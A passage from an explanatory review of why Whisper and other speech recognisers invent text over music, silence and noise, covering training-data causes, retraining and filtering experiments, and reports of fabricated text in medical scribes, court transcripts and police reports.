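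The projection paper's results suggest that the effect is spread across layers. In Whisper medium, projecting at two layers instead of one reduced invented text on ESC-50 from 2.75% to 0.13%, but raised the share of clean speech rejected from 4.07% to 11.07%. In all three studies, the strongest versions of the intervention made speech recognition worse, so the signals behind invented text overlap with those Whisper needs for real words.

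The studies also measured different things. Only Wang's team counted text without first filtering it by the no-speech probability, so its results are the best evidence about what makes the decoder produce text. The other two studies mainly show how to make Whisper's existing speech detector more sensitive. Someone could compare the studies by applying all three changes to one model and recording the no-speech probability and unfiltered text for every clip.

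Finding where the invented text originates would take a different experiment. A researcher could run the model on one clip that produces text and one that does not, then copy the internal signals from the second run into the first, one component at a time, to see which copies stop the text. Copying signals in the other direction would show which components are enough to start it.

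## Changing the training data and filtering input or output

If Whisper transcribes the sound of a fan as "thank you" because of the transcripts it was trained on, training it on different transcripts should change its output. Removing the fan noise from the recording should also help, whatever the model learned. Developers have tried both, mostly to get cleaner transcripts, but their results also test the explanations for these errors.

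### Subtitles over music

The usual explanation for "thanks for watching" is that Whisper's training data included video subtitles that ran over music or silence. At the end of a video, a farewell or a translator's credit may stay on screen while only music plays. In one of Whisper's 30-second training segments, this would have become an example with music as the input and the subtitle as the correct output. OpenAI's filter for machine-made transcripts would not have caught it, because a person wrote the subtitle.

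The main evidence that these phrases come from subtitles in the training data is their wording. People rarely say the Amara.org subtitle credit or the Russian "to be continued" aloud, but both appear on screen. If Whisper were only producing the most common spoken phrases, ordinary conversational words would be more likely.

"Thank you for watching" is weaker evidence. Presenters often say it over closing music, so Whisper could have learned to connect music with the phrase from correct transcripts. In that case, cleaning up mismatched subtitles would not get rid of it.

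Nobody has shown the link directly. OpenAI could search its transcripts for these phrases and listen to the matching audio, but it has not published the data. An outside group could train two recognisers on public YouTube audio, one with all the subtitles and one without the subtitles that cover wordless stretches, and compare their transcripts of music.

OpenAI's experience with speakers' names is the closest thing to such a test. An early version of Whisper stopped guessing the names after a short round of training on transcripts that left them out. Training transcripts can therefore cause Whisper to output text that matches nothing in the audio, and further training can stop it. The farewells probably have the same cause, but that is still an inference.

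### What a hallucination filter throws away

In distillation, developers train a new recogniser, the student, on transcripts that an existing one, the teacher, has written. Whisper is a popular teacher.

Suppose the teacher model transcribes a clip of music as "thank you for watching". If the developer keeps the clip, the student model learns the mistake, and if the developer deletes it, the student learns nothing about music. Replacing the text with an empty transcript teaches the student the right answer.

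As Zolkepli argues, developers usually delete such clips, which removes nearly every example whose correct transcript is empty. Distil-Whisper's developers, for instance, selected transcripts by word error rate. That measure is undefined for a clip without speech, so such a clip can't pass the filter in the usual way.

*Granary* (2025) describes a much larger case, a collection in 25 European languages for which Whisper large-v3 was the main teacher model. The researchers built their filters partly because Whisper handles noise and non-speech poorly. They kept 643,000 of 1.06 million hours of audio (60.7%) and removed about half of the YouTube audio.

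In *Canary-1B-v2 & Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v3*, Sekoyan, Koluguri and colleagues (2025) then took 36,000 hours of non-speech that Granary's filters had rejected, gave it empty transcripts and added it to the training data for NVIDIA's Canary-1B-v2. One stated aim was to counter hallucinations inherited from Whisper's transcripts. The added audio equals about 9% of the hours the filters discarded and makes up 2% of the model's training data. A hallucination filter can therefore also help find the non-speech examples missing from training data, with little extra work.

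The second model in the same paper, Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v3, may not have been trained on them. The paper gives the model's training data as about 660,000 hours, which matches the amount of transcribed speech alone.

Zolkepli also assumes that a student keeps the teacher's habit on sounds the student never trained on. That is plausible, but Zolkepli did not test Distil-Whisper. Wang and colleagues mention that its developers found it less prone to hallucination on long recordings than the original Whisper. Those tests used speech, so they are weak evidence about music or noise without speech. A proper test would be to train two students on the same speech, one with the rejected clips deleted and the other with those clips relabelled as empty.

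### Training on empty transcripts

After training on such clips, the first Canary model produced about a quarter less text for music and noise. This is the cleanest measurement of the clips' effect.

Puvvada and colleagues added 300 hours of non-speech clips lasting ten seconds or less, about 0.4% of the transcription data. They treated non-speech as a language of its own and sampled each language in proportion to the square root of its hours. Counting only the transcription data, this rule would raise non-speech to about 3.5% of the examples. They added the clips only in the second of two training stages.

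Training on more non-speech audio did not produce a model that writes less text when there is no speech. Canary-1B-v2 was trained on about 120 times as much, but according to its NVIDIA model card, *Canary 1B v2*, it wrote 134.7 characters per minute on the same 48 hours of music and noise. Whisper large-v3 wrote 114.8, and the first Canary wrote 95.6 even without any such training. NVIDIA's Canary 180M Flash, which has less than a fifth as many parameters as Canary-1B-v2, wrote 91.5.

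The comparison is rough, because the newer model handles 25 languages instead of four and NVIDIA may have run the tests with different settings. The order of training may also matter. Sekoyan's team ended training with 10,000 steps on four equally weighted groups of speech data, with no non-speech group, so the model may have partly forgotten to return empty transcripts for non-speech. When an abrupt version of this stage made the model worse on one of the speech collections, the researchers suspected similar forgetting and switched to a gradual version.

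Measuring the output on noise before and after the last stage would settle this. The paper doesn't include that measurement or a comparison with a model trained without the 36,000 hours, so the effect of the added audio in this model is unknown.

### A quiet model that also misses speech

The largest reduction comes from the Malay version of Whisper turbo. The company Mesolitica trained it on data that included a large block of AudioSet clips and a separate noise subset of 13,400 rows. In Zolkepli's benchmark, it wrote words for 9.3% of everyday sounds, compared with 80.7% for turbo, but it recovered only 41.1% of the spoken stock phrases, compared with 68.0% for turbo. Zolkepli says the model started from large-v3, which makes both changes look slightly larger, but the paper's own list gives turbo as the starting point.

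Zolkepli concludes that the model learned to write less, not to detect silence. But specialisation in Malay may explain part of the loss of spoken phrases. The Malay version of large-v2 lost even more of them, although it still wrote words for 76.0% of the sounds. Scoring the Malay phrases separately would show how much of the loss came from specialisation and how much from the empty transcripts.

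### Recordings in which the phrases are real

A model trained on music with empty transcripts can learn to suppress "thank you for watching" everywhere, without learning to tell music from a voice, if the phrase is never the right answer in its training data. Zolkepli's remedy is to add recordings in which a voice says the phrase, so that only the sound distinguishes the two cases.

The phrases came from Zolkepli's 100-language collection of phrases that Whisper had hallucinated, which includes the lists that NVIDIA used to filter hallucinations out of Granary. Zolkepli dropped phrases that appeared only once, because most were fragments, and kept 3,882 in 85 languages, typically two words long. Text-to-speech software then turned them into audio. In 33 languages the software had effectively used a single voice, so the model could have learned to recognise that voice instead of the phrase.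 Zolkepli added more voices in 26 languages. After quality checks, 22,845 clips were available for training.

To measure the effect of the spoken phrases, Zolkepli trained large-v3 further in 33 set-ups, once with the phrases and once without them in each. Thirty used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to them. The rank sets the size of these matrices. The other three set-ups changed all the weights. Every run lasted 1,000 steps of 16 clips.

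In 31 of the 33 pairs, adding the spoken phrases reduced the share of voice-free recordings for which the model output words, by a median of 11.8 percentage points. Phrase recovery rose in 32 pairs, by a median of 18.6 points. The average character error rate over 58 languages was lower in 31 pairs, while English accuracy hardly differed.

The table shows the original model and four of the pairs. The three LoRA pairs used the highest learning rate in the experiment, so each step changed the weights the most. The last pair changed all the weights at the lowest learning rate.

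| Model | Spoken phrases in training | Words on voice-free recordings | Phrases recovered | WER, English audiobooks | Mean character error rate, 58 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original large-v3 | – | 99.9% | 69.8% | 3.5% | 30.5% |
| LoRA, rank 16 | no | 97.9% | 58.5% | 3.6% | 53.7% |
| LoRA, rank 16 | yes | 61.1% | 81.0% | 3.5% | 38.5% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | no | 15.0% | 51.1% | 4.1% | 68.0% |
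| LoRA, rank 64 | yes | 47.8% | 82.7% | 4.1% | 39.8% |
| LoRA, rank 128 | no | 7.1% | 29.2% | 11.3% | 83.9% |
| LoRA, rank 128 | yes | 24.1% | 81.6% | 4.7% | 46.4% |
| All weights | no | 93.1% | 53.5% | 3.5% | 79.7% |
| All weights | yes | 91.8% | 50.4% | 3.5% | 88.6% |

The spoken phrases led to more words on voice-free recordings in only two pairs, rank 64 and rank 128. In both, the model without the phrases had lost much of its ability to transcribe speech. Recovery fell in only one pair, the last in the table, so high learning rates do not explain every exception.

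Zolkepli picks the rank 64 model with spoken phrases as the best. It wrote words for 1 of the 42 near-silent clips (2.4%), down from 26 (61.9%). The share of voice-free recordings for which it wrote words fell from 99.9% to 47.8%, while phrase recovery rose by 13 points.

The model's counterpart without the spoken phrases wrote words for only 15.0% of those recordings, so the phrases do not explain why the model wrote words for so few. The phrases seem to have preserved its ability to transcribe speech, while the empty transcripts made it write words for fewer of the recordings.

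Retraining also made the model less accurate in other languages. The average character error rate rose from 30.5% to 39.8%, and all 66 retrained models did worse on this measure than the original. The spoken phrases reduced the damage but did not prevent it. Each run used only 16,000 clips, and much of the speech was Malay, so longer training on a better balance of languages might do less harm, though Zolkepli has not tested this.

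The gains are smaller for a developer who cannot accept lower accuracy in English. Zolkepli found that the spoken phrases reduced words on voice-free recordings in all 30 pairs in which both models kept their English word error rate at or below 4.0%. But this limit excludes the model that Zolkepli calls the best, and among the models that meet it, the one that wrote words least often still did so for 61.1% of the recordings.

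### What the pairs can prove

The models in each pair differ in their share of empty transcripts as well as in the stock phrases. The transcript is empty for 77% of the training clips without the phrases and 47% with them, or about 12,300 and 7,600 clips in a run of 16,000. Zolkepli regards this difference as part of the method, since the phrases are meant to balance the empty clips.

The difference probably explains some of the improvement in phrase recovery, because a model that trains on more speech should transcribe more of it. It does not explain the drop in invented words well. If the number of empty transcripts were what mattered, the models with more of them should have invented fewer words, but in 31 of 33 pairs they did not.

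The spoken phrases also added many languages that the rest of the training data barely covered, and any speech in those languages might have protected the model in the same way. The test phrases came from the same collection and the same kinds of synthetic voices, so some of the gain in recovery may reflect familiarity with the voice software, as Zolkepli acknowledges. A useful control would replace the stock phrases with the same number of ordinary sentences, spoken by the same voices in the same languages.

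The 33 pairs are also not independent experiments, because they all started from one model and used the same clips. In one of the 31 favourable pairs, the model without the phrases had broken down during training and got 98.5% of English words wrong, which made it easy to beat. The agreement between pairs shows that the result holds across many settings, but not that it would hold for another recogniser or set of recordings.

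When the training data included the spoken phrases, training the decoder's and encoder's feed-forward layers (which process each position separately) as well as the attention layers reduced invented words in 15 out of 15 comparisons. Without the phrases, it did so in only 7 out of 15. Wang's team got Whisper to invent much less text from city noise by retraining only three attention heads per layer, so Zolkepli goes too far in concluding that learning to stop happens in the feed-forward layers.

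The other finding is that a developer who chose between the two mixes by training loss would usually pick the model that transcribes speech worse. Of the 30 LoRA models trained without the phrases, 28 ended with a lower training loss than every LoRA model trained with them. Empty transcripts are easy to predict, so a mix with many of them lowers the training loss.

### Decoder settings

Filters don't change the model, so they can help someone who uses Whisper but cannot retrain it. The simplest step is to change the decoder's settings, but this can make hallucinations more common. Barański's team detected more of them when the decoder kept three candidate texts instead of one. One possible reason is that a repeating loop of text becomes very predictable once it has started, so it scores well against other candidates.

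Lowering the no-speech threshold makes the software discard more text, but *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* reports that a change from 0.6 to 0.5 hardly helps large-v3. The average rate of invented text over three sound collections fell only from 47.2% to 46.0%, probably because large-v3 gives many wordless clips a no-speech probability far below either threshold.

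When this filter makes a mistake, it deletes everything in the segment, and the transcript gives a reader no sign that somebody spoke.

### Cutting out the wordless parts

A voice activity detector (VAD) marks the stretches of a recording that seem to contain speech, and the software passes only those to Whisper. Barański's team tried two detectors on recordings that combined speech with other sounds. Without a filter, the word error rate was 104.8%, which means more errors than spoken words. With Silero VAD, it was 8.0%. When the team also removed phrases on its list of common hallucinations, the rate fell to 6.5%.

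These figures support the earlier finding that the errors come mainly from the stretches without words. Cutting out those stretches removed more than nine-tenths of the errors, which could not have happened if the added sounds had mostly caused errors by making the words hard to hear.

Wang's team nevertheless considers detectors too unreliable, because a later version of Silero classified only 61% of the clips in ESC-50 correctly. Both results can be right because they measure different things.

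The ESC-50 figure counts clips, none of which is supposed to contain speech. If a detector marks one second of a five-second clip as speech, the whole clip may count as an error, even though the detector would still remove four-fifths of the sound. Wang's team does not explain how it turned the detector's output into a single label for each clip.

Word error rate rises with every word the model inserts. Suppose a recording has 20 spoken words followed by 30 seconds of traffic. Without a detector, Whisper might write "so" 100 times over the traffic, adding 500 percentage points. If a detector cuts all but one second of the traffic and Whisper writes "thank you" for the rest, the rate rises by only 10 points. The detector still fails on this clip by the per-clip measure, even though it has reduced the inserted words from 100 to 2.

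The results also depend on which sounds are tested. ESC-50 includes laughter, coughing and crying babies, which sound more like speech than traffic does. The detector's version and sensitivity may also have differed between the two tests.

A third result, from the projection paper, is closer to Barański's. Whisper large-v3 with a detector in front of it wrote text for an average of 5.24% of the clips in ESC-50, UrbanSound8K and FSD50K. Since that is an average over three collections, the rate for ESC-50 alone can't have been above 15.7%. If a detector let 39% of the ESC-50 clips through and Whisper wrote text for 44% of those, as it did for the unfiltered clips, the rate would be about 17%. The detector therefore probably did somewhat better than Wang's figure suggests, or passed on too little of each clip for Whisper to write anything.

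It is unclear which detector that was. The paper cites Silero in describing its method, but in the results it names WhisperX, a program that adds a detector to Whisper.

Detectors delete any speech they miss, and the recogniser cannot correct the mistake because it never receives the sound. WhisperX lost none of the LibriSpeech recordings, and its word error rate on the clean ones was 2.67%, compared with 4.06% for Whisper alone. WhisperX also changes how recordings are divided up, so the detector may not account for all of the improvement. LibriSpeech consists of audiobooks, which are an easy test for a detector. These tests include no speech that is easier to miss, such as a whisper, a one-word answer across a room or a voice under loud machinery.

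For speakers with long pauses, a detector would remove the gaps in which Whisper tends to invent sentences, but it might also remove weak or slurred words next to them. Measuring both effects would require recordings of these speakers with every word marked, including the faint ones.

### Deleting known phrases

Whisper often invents the same phrases, so a program can search for them in the finished text. Barański's team built a list of these phrases, and Zolkepli's collection includes a version with 294 phrases. In Barański's test, removing listed phrases after filtering the audio with Silero cut the word error rate by a further 1.5 points.

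A list of common invented phrases does much less on its own. In the projection paper, a list of the phrases that Whisper wrote most often for 1,200 ESC-50 clips lowered large-v3's rate of invented text on other ESC-50 clips from 44.25% to 38.75%. The same list made almost no difference on UrbanSound8K. Evidently, the phrases invented most often for one collection are not necessarily common in another.

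Longer lists catch more invented text. Zolkepli compared Whisper's output with a collection of 40,891 phrases. On recordings in which a detector found no speech, 53.6% of large-v3's texts and 72.1% of turbo's exactly matched a phrase in the collection. Roughly a fifth of the texts for clips with speech also matched. Some of those were probably invented too, but the rest were things people really said, and a filter using the collection would have deleted them.

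Filtering out "thank you" would remove a patient's reply to a doctor, but a filter that leaves it in misses a quarter of the texts in Barański's main test. People also say "thanks for watching" at the end of videos, so a company that makes subtitles cannot safely delete that phrase either.

A filter for loops has the same weakness. If it removed every immediate repetition, it would shorten "no, no, no" to "no" and could drop digits from a telephone number. In Malay, where repeating a word often changes its meaning, it would turn "buku-buku" (books) into "buku" (book). A limit of, say, six repetitions in a row would preserve all of these but leave short loops in the transcript.

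Zolkepli suggests that a phrase list works only once the software has established that nobody is speaking. But if the detector were perfect, the software could discard all text from those stretches and wouldn't need the list. Combining the two makes more sense when the detector's result is uncertain, because the software could then delete "thanks for watching" but keep "call an ambulance". Judging by the share of large-v3's texts that match the collection exactly, this would leave almost half of the invented texts in place.

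## Reports from systems in use

Recordings from everyday use rarely come with a correct transcript to check against. The strongest evidence on natural speech comes from Koenecke and colleagues, who sent 13,140 segments of recorded interviews to OpenAI's Whisper service in April 2023 and again in May. Each segment was about one sentence long. The 437 speakers, some with aphasia and the rest in a control group, described pictures, retold fairy tales and talked about their lives.

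### Finding invented text by running Whisper twice

To find hallucinations, the team used a program to pick out segments whose transcripts differed by several tokens between the two runs and were longer than the human transcript. People then reviewed these segments and confirmed invented text in 187 of them, or 1.4%. One speaker said "pick the bread and peanut butter". In April, Whisper added an instruction about softened butter in a large mixing bowl, and in May it added one about dipping sticks in egg wash.

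The two runs produced 312 transcripts with invented text, so Whisper must have failed on 125 of the 187 segments both times and on 62 only once. The invented words changed between runs, but Whisper mostly failed on the same segments, so something in those recordings probably makes it fail.

The method misses any invented text that is identical in both runs. If Whisper added "thank you for watching" to the same segment in April and May, the program would detect no difference. The method is therefore most likely to miss the stock phrases that Whisper often produces for non-speech.

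The changes between runs are surprising because the team left the temperature at its default of zero. Koenecke and colleagues suspect that Whisper relies too much on language modelling. Another possible cause is the random retries in OpenAI's software. If the online service also uses them, they could explain why some of the invented text is so incoherent, a puzzle raised in Language Log's *Psychotic Whisper*.

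The researchers classed 38% of the 312 transcripts as harmful. They found violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes in 19%; made-up names, relationships or health problems in 13%; and false authority, such as invented web addresses, in 8%. When one speaker described a boy taking an umbrella, Whisper added that he had "killed a number of people". But the categories are broad enough to include "That's my daughter" and "Thank you for watching!", and how much damage such phrases do depends on who reads the transcript and why.

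### How much pauses explain

Whisper invented text for 1.7% of the segments from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of those from the control group. A voice activity detector found little or no voice in 41% of the average segment from speakers with aphasia, compared with 15% for the control group.

Within each group, however, the segments with invented text contained only slightly more wordless time than the others (42.4% against 40.6% with aphasia, and 16.2% against 15.4% without). The team also fitted a logistic regression, which estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. Its coefficient for the wordless share is 0.951, so an increase from 15% to 41% multiplies the odds of invented text by

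e^(0.951 × 0.26) ≈ 1.28

Pauses seem to matter, but they explain only part of the pattern, since ten more spoken words multiply the odds of hallucination by 1.75. Barański's experiment is better evidence that pauses cause hallucinations, because his team added silence to recordings that Whisper had transcribed correctly.

The comparison between the groups also depends on the unit. Segments from speakers with aphasia lasted twice as long on average as those from the control group and contained fewer words. Whisper invented text in about 4 segments per hour of audio for speakers with aphasia and 5.6 for the control group. Per 1,000 spoken words, it did so in 1.4 segments for speakers with aphasia and 0.8 for the control group. The count per word is fairer for someone who needs a conversation transcribed, because people with aphasia take longer to say the same amount.

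### Other vendors and a later version

Koenecke's team tested six rival products from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI on the 187 segments and found no comparable invented text. The team concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI at the time.

The test cannot show how often any of the six rivals invents text on other recordings, because the team chose segments on which Whisper had failed. A rival that invented text as often as Whisper, but on unrelated segments, would still have had about an 11% chance of inventing nothing in the test. It is unlikely that all six were that prone to hallucination and passed by luck.

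In December 2023, the team ran the 187 segments through Whisper again, and only 12 (about 6%) still produced invented text. Some drop was likely because the segments had been chosen for having failed before, but the runs in the spring had failed on an average of about 83% of them. The much lower rate in December therefore points to a real improvement, which the researchers attribute to an update in late November.

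The overall rate may have fallen less. In a random sample of 250 segments from the full set, one had a new hallucination, so the true rate of new hallucinations could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about 2%.

### From one segment to a whole recording

A rate of 1% per segment sounds low, but an interview contains many segments. Language Log calculates the chance that a recording of 100 segments contains no hallucinations:

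0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

For speakers with aphasia, the post gives a chance of about 15%, but it uses 0.019, a p-value from the original paper, as the rate. The correct rate is 1.7%, which gives a chance of 18%.

The calculation assumes that failures are independent. A commenter on the post thinks they probably cluster, and guesses that nine interviews in ten might have almost no failures while the tenth has them in nearly 10% of its segments. The average would still be about 1%, but around 90% of interviews would be clean instead of 37%. Koenecke's team published its transcripts and labels, so someone could count the affected speakers.

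The same arithmetic helps to interpret much higher figures from developers. *OpenAI's transcription tool hallucinates more than any other, experts say* (Burke and Schellmann, 2024) describes a researcher who found hallucinations in eight of every ten transcripts of public meetings, and a developer who found them in nearly all of 26,000 transcripts. At 1% per segment, a recording of 160 segments, or about half an hour, has an 80% chance of containing a hallucination. These reports therefore don't contradict Koenecke's rate, but the article doesn't explain how the developers counted hallucinations. Schellmann also co-wrote the Koenecke study, so the two sources are not fully independent.

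### Two Google models on television news

Google's Chirp was one of the six products that passed Koenecke's test. Its successor, Chirp 2, invents text, according to *Comparing GCP's Chirp & Chirp 2 ASR Models*, a six-month comparison by the GDELT Project, which analyses news media from around the world. The main example is a three-minute clip from Belarusian television whose soundtrack is mostly music without words. Chirp left the music out of its transcript, but Chirp 2 transcribed it as the Russian for "I don't know that" and "I can't", each repeated dozens of times.

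The next day, the GDELT Project published a comparison that used an American news broadcast. Chirp 2 left out whole spoken sentences, including a pilot's request to return to Portland. It also changed "the surprise endorsement" to the more common wording, "a surprise endorsement".

In one of the project's own examples, an advertisement about rents, Chirp left out several sung lines, most of which Chirp 2 transcribed. This contradicts the project's conclusion that Chirp neither invents nor drops passages. Because Chirp tends to skip music, it can miss sung words, much as the recognisers that output less text in Zolkepli's tests missed real phrases.

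A newer recogniser can therefore handle non-speech worse than the one it replaces, even when it is better at difficult words. The comparison does not show why, because the two products may differ in many aspects of training and design. It also does not show how often each product makes such errors. The GDELT Project's *Television News Visual Explorer* reports using Chirp, the older model, on 5.15 million broadcasts, but the project's published comparison consists of a few selected clips. These come from television news, where music is often mixed with speech, so they may be a poor guide to performance on telephone calls or meetings.

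### Silence, game music and a pause in a podcast

Some individual reports are easy to check with a silent audio file. In *The Sound of Silence*, Healy relays a complaint that Whisper always transcribes complete silence in Arabic as "Translation by Nancy Qunqar". Other users reported a subtitle credit to the broadcaster ZDF in German and a reminder to like and subscribe in Romanian. They blamed video subtitles in the training data, as researchers do. A different version of Whisper or different settings may change the result. One German user got "Vielen Dank" (thank you very much) instead of the ZDF credit.

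In *Whisper output for an empty audio*, a user reports that large-v3 transcribed empty files 1 to 20 seconds long as "you" and birdsong as "Thank you". Another recogniser returned nothing for the empty audio.

The Game Boy case that lazerwalker described in October 2023 is also fairly convincing. Listeners compared the output of Adobe's tool to the nonsense speech in old video games, and a faint voice in the recording is an unlikely explanation because the music had no vocals. Another user noted that Krisp, a different noise-removal tool, does roughly the opposite with songs, leaving mostly the singing.

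A podcaster's report from June 2025 looked similar at first, but the sound turned out to be a faint voice. In *Does Enhance hallucinate?*, the podcaster wrote that Adobe's tool had turned a pause with very faint background noise into "a weird japanese sounding sentence". Another user replied that the same thing had happened to them because of sound leaking from a headset, too faint to stand out in the waveform. A follow-up message the next day confirmed that the tool had picked up the voice from another track and amplified it into gibberish.

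The result was still bad, but the tool had distorted a real voice instead of inventing one. This could only be determined from the original recording, because the gibberish was at full volume in the enhanced version and nothing there indicated its source. Adobe had also released a second version of its enhancer by February 2025 (Jiroudek, 2025, *What's new in Adobe Podcast?*), so the two cases may involve different models.

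### Doctors' notes

Medical "scribes" are programs that write notes from the audio of consultations. They usually combine a recogniser with a language model that summarises the transcript, so an invented statement can come from either part. In 2024, Burke and Schellmann reported that more than 30,000 clinicians used a Whisper-based scribe from the company Nabla, although OpenAI advised against using Whisper for high-stakes decisions. Nabla knew that Whisper could hallucinate and said it was addressing the problem. It required clinicians to approve each note but deleted the original audio.

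The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined how the province had tested 20 AI scribes before approving them. Each scribe processed the same two simulated consultations. Nine fabricated information, such as a referral for therapy or a finding of "no masses" that nobody had mentioned. Twelve recorded the wrong drug, and 17 missed details about mental health in at least one consultation.

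Accuracy counted for only 4% of the score, so a vendor could score zero on it and still be approved. The vendors also ran the recordings themselves and sent in the notes, so they could have tried several times and submitted the best version. The real error rates may therefore be higher. But the recordings contained conversations, and the evaluators judged only the finished notes, so the test provides no evidence that pauses or background noise caused the fabrications.

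The responsible minister replied that the errors had occurred in testing, not in actual visits, according to Futurism's *Doctors' AI Systems Are Hallucinating Nonexistent Medical Issues During Appointments With Patients*. Mondaq's *Double Checking Doctor Notes* adds that officials had received no reports of harm linked to the roughly 5,000 doctors using scribes. The lack of reports is only weak reassurance, because a plausible false statement can go unnoticed in a patient's record. Ontario expected doctors to review the notes but did not require them to confirm in the software that they had.

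Patients catch some errors. Digital Trends' *UK health advocates warn AI transcription tools could put patients at risk* describes a scan that found "null demyelination", meaning no sign of this type of nerve damage, but the AI tool recorded that the patient had it. The tool lost a negation rather than inventing speech from noise, but this kind of error is just as dangerous in a medical record.

### Courts and police reports

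In July 2026, the Indiana Court of Appeals criticised a trial transcript that it suspected a court reporter had prepared with generative AI. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Notes Apparent AI-Generated Errors in Court Reporter's Transcript* (2026) reproduces the passage. The transcript contained wrong names and typing errors that changed the meaning of testimony. It also listed the bailiff as the speaker of an objection and the court as the speaker of the prosecution's closing argument. The judges inferred the use of AI from the kinds of errors and did not identify any invented speech.

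The judges could recognise that error without a recording because bailiffs do not raise objections, but they would have needed one to detect a believable invented sentence in a witness's answer.

A police case from Utah is closer to the podcaster's. In *That time when an AI police report hallucinated an officer*, Sims explains that Draft One, which writes police reports from body-camera audio, produced one in which an officer turned into a frog. The film *The Princess and the Frog* had been playing in the background. The recogniser may have transcribed the film correctly, and the language model then treated its dialogue as part of the incident. A speech detector would not have prevented this, because the film contains speech. The officer noticed the error before submitting the report, but an error based on dialogue from a crime drama might have been harder to spot.

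### What vendors have changed

OpenAI now offers successors to Whisper. *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) reports that, in an internal test with background noise and silence, a transcription model from December 2025 produced about 90% fewer hallucinations than Whisper v2 and about 70% fewer than OpenAI's previous GPT-4o transcription models. These figures imply that the previous models produced about two-thirds fewer hallucinations than Whisper v2. They do not show how often the new model still hallucinates, and outsiders cannot compare the result with other tests without the clips and the scoring rule.

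OpenAI's *Migrate from Whisper to GPT-Transcribe and GPT-Live-Transcribe* (2026) introduces newer models and advises developers to test them with background noise and empty audio. Developers can supply keywords, such as the names of medicines, to help the model recognise them, and the guide recommends checking that the model does not insert keywords nobody said. It also advises developers who need ready-made subtitle files to keep using the old Whisper service.

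Google offers optional filters. Google Cloud's *Chirp 3 Transcription* describes a built-in denoiser and a threshold for how loud speech must be relative to the background. Google Cloud's *Chirp 2* lists the same options for the model that the GDELT Project tested. A higher threshold filters out more noise but also requires people to speak louder, so a patient's quiet answer could be removed along with the sound of the air conditioning.

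Both Google models also return a confidence value for each word, but the documentation warns that this value "isn't truly a confidence score", so developers cannot rely on it to flag invented words.

### When nobody keeps the audio

Without the recording, a reader can still spot a subtitle credit, a phrase repeated 50 times or a sentence in the wrong language. Someone who was present may notice a false statement if they read the transcript while they still remember the conversation. Other records can also help, such as a pharmacy's list showing that a patient never took a drug that appears in the doctor's note.

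Invented text is much harder to detect when it is believable. In a reply to lazerwalker, one user mentions a journalist who gave Whisper only the track with an interviewee's answers. Whisper occasionally inserted made-up questions between the answers. A reader would expect questions there and have no reason to doubt them.

Omissions are even harder to notice, since the text may read smoothly without the missing sentence. Nor can anyone run the recogniser a second time, as Koenecke's team did, once the audio is gone. William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, told Burke and Schellmann, "You can't catch errors if you take away the ground truth".

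Christian Vogler, who is deaf and directs a technology programme at Gallaudet University, pointed out that deaf people who rely on captions cannot tell fabricated text from real captions, even when the audio exists.

Nabla said that it deleted recordings for "data safety reasons", which is a reasonable concern with medical conversations. Before deleting the audio, a company could run two different recognisers and mark the passages where they disagree, or mark any text that falls in a stretch where a detector found no speech. The doctor would then know which sentences to check while they still remembered the visit well. If the company kept the recording until the doctor had approved the note, the doctor could also listen to those passages.
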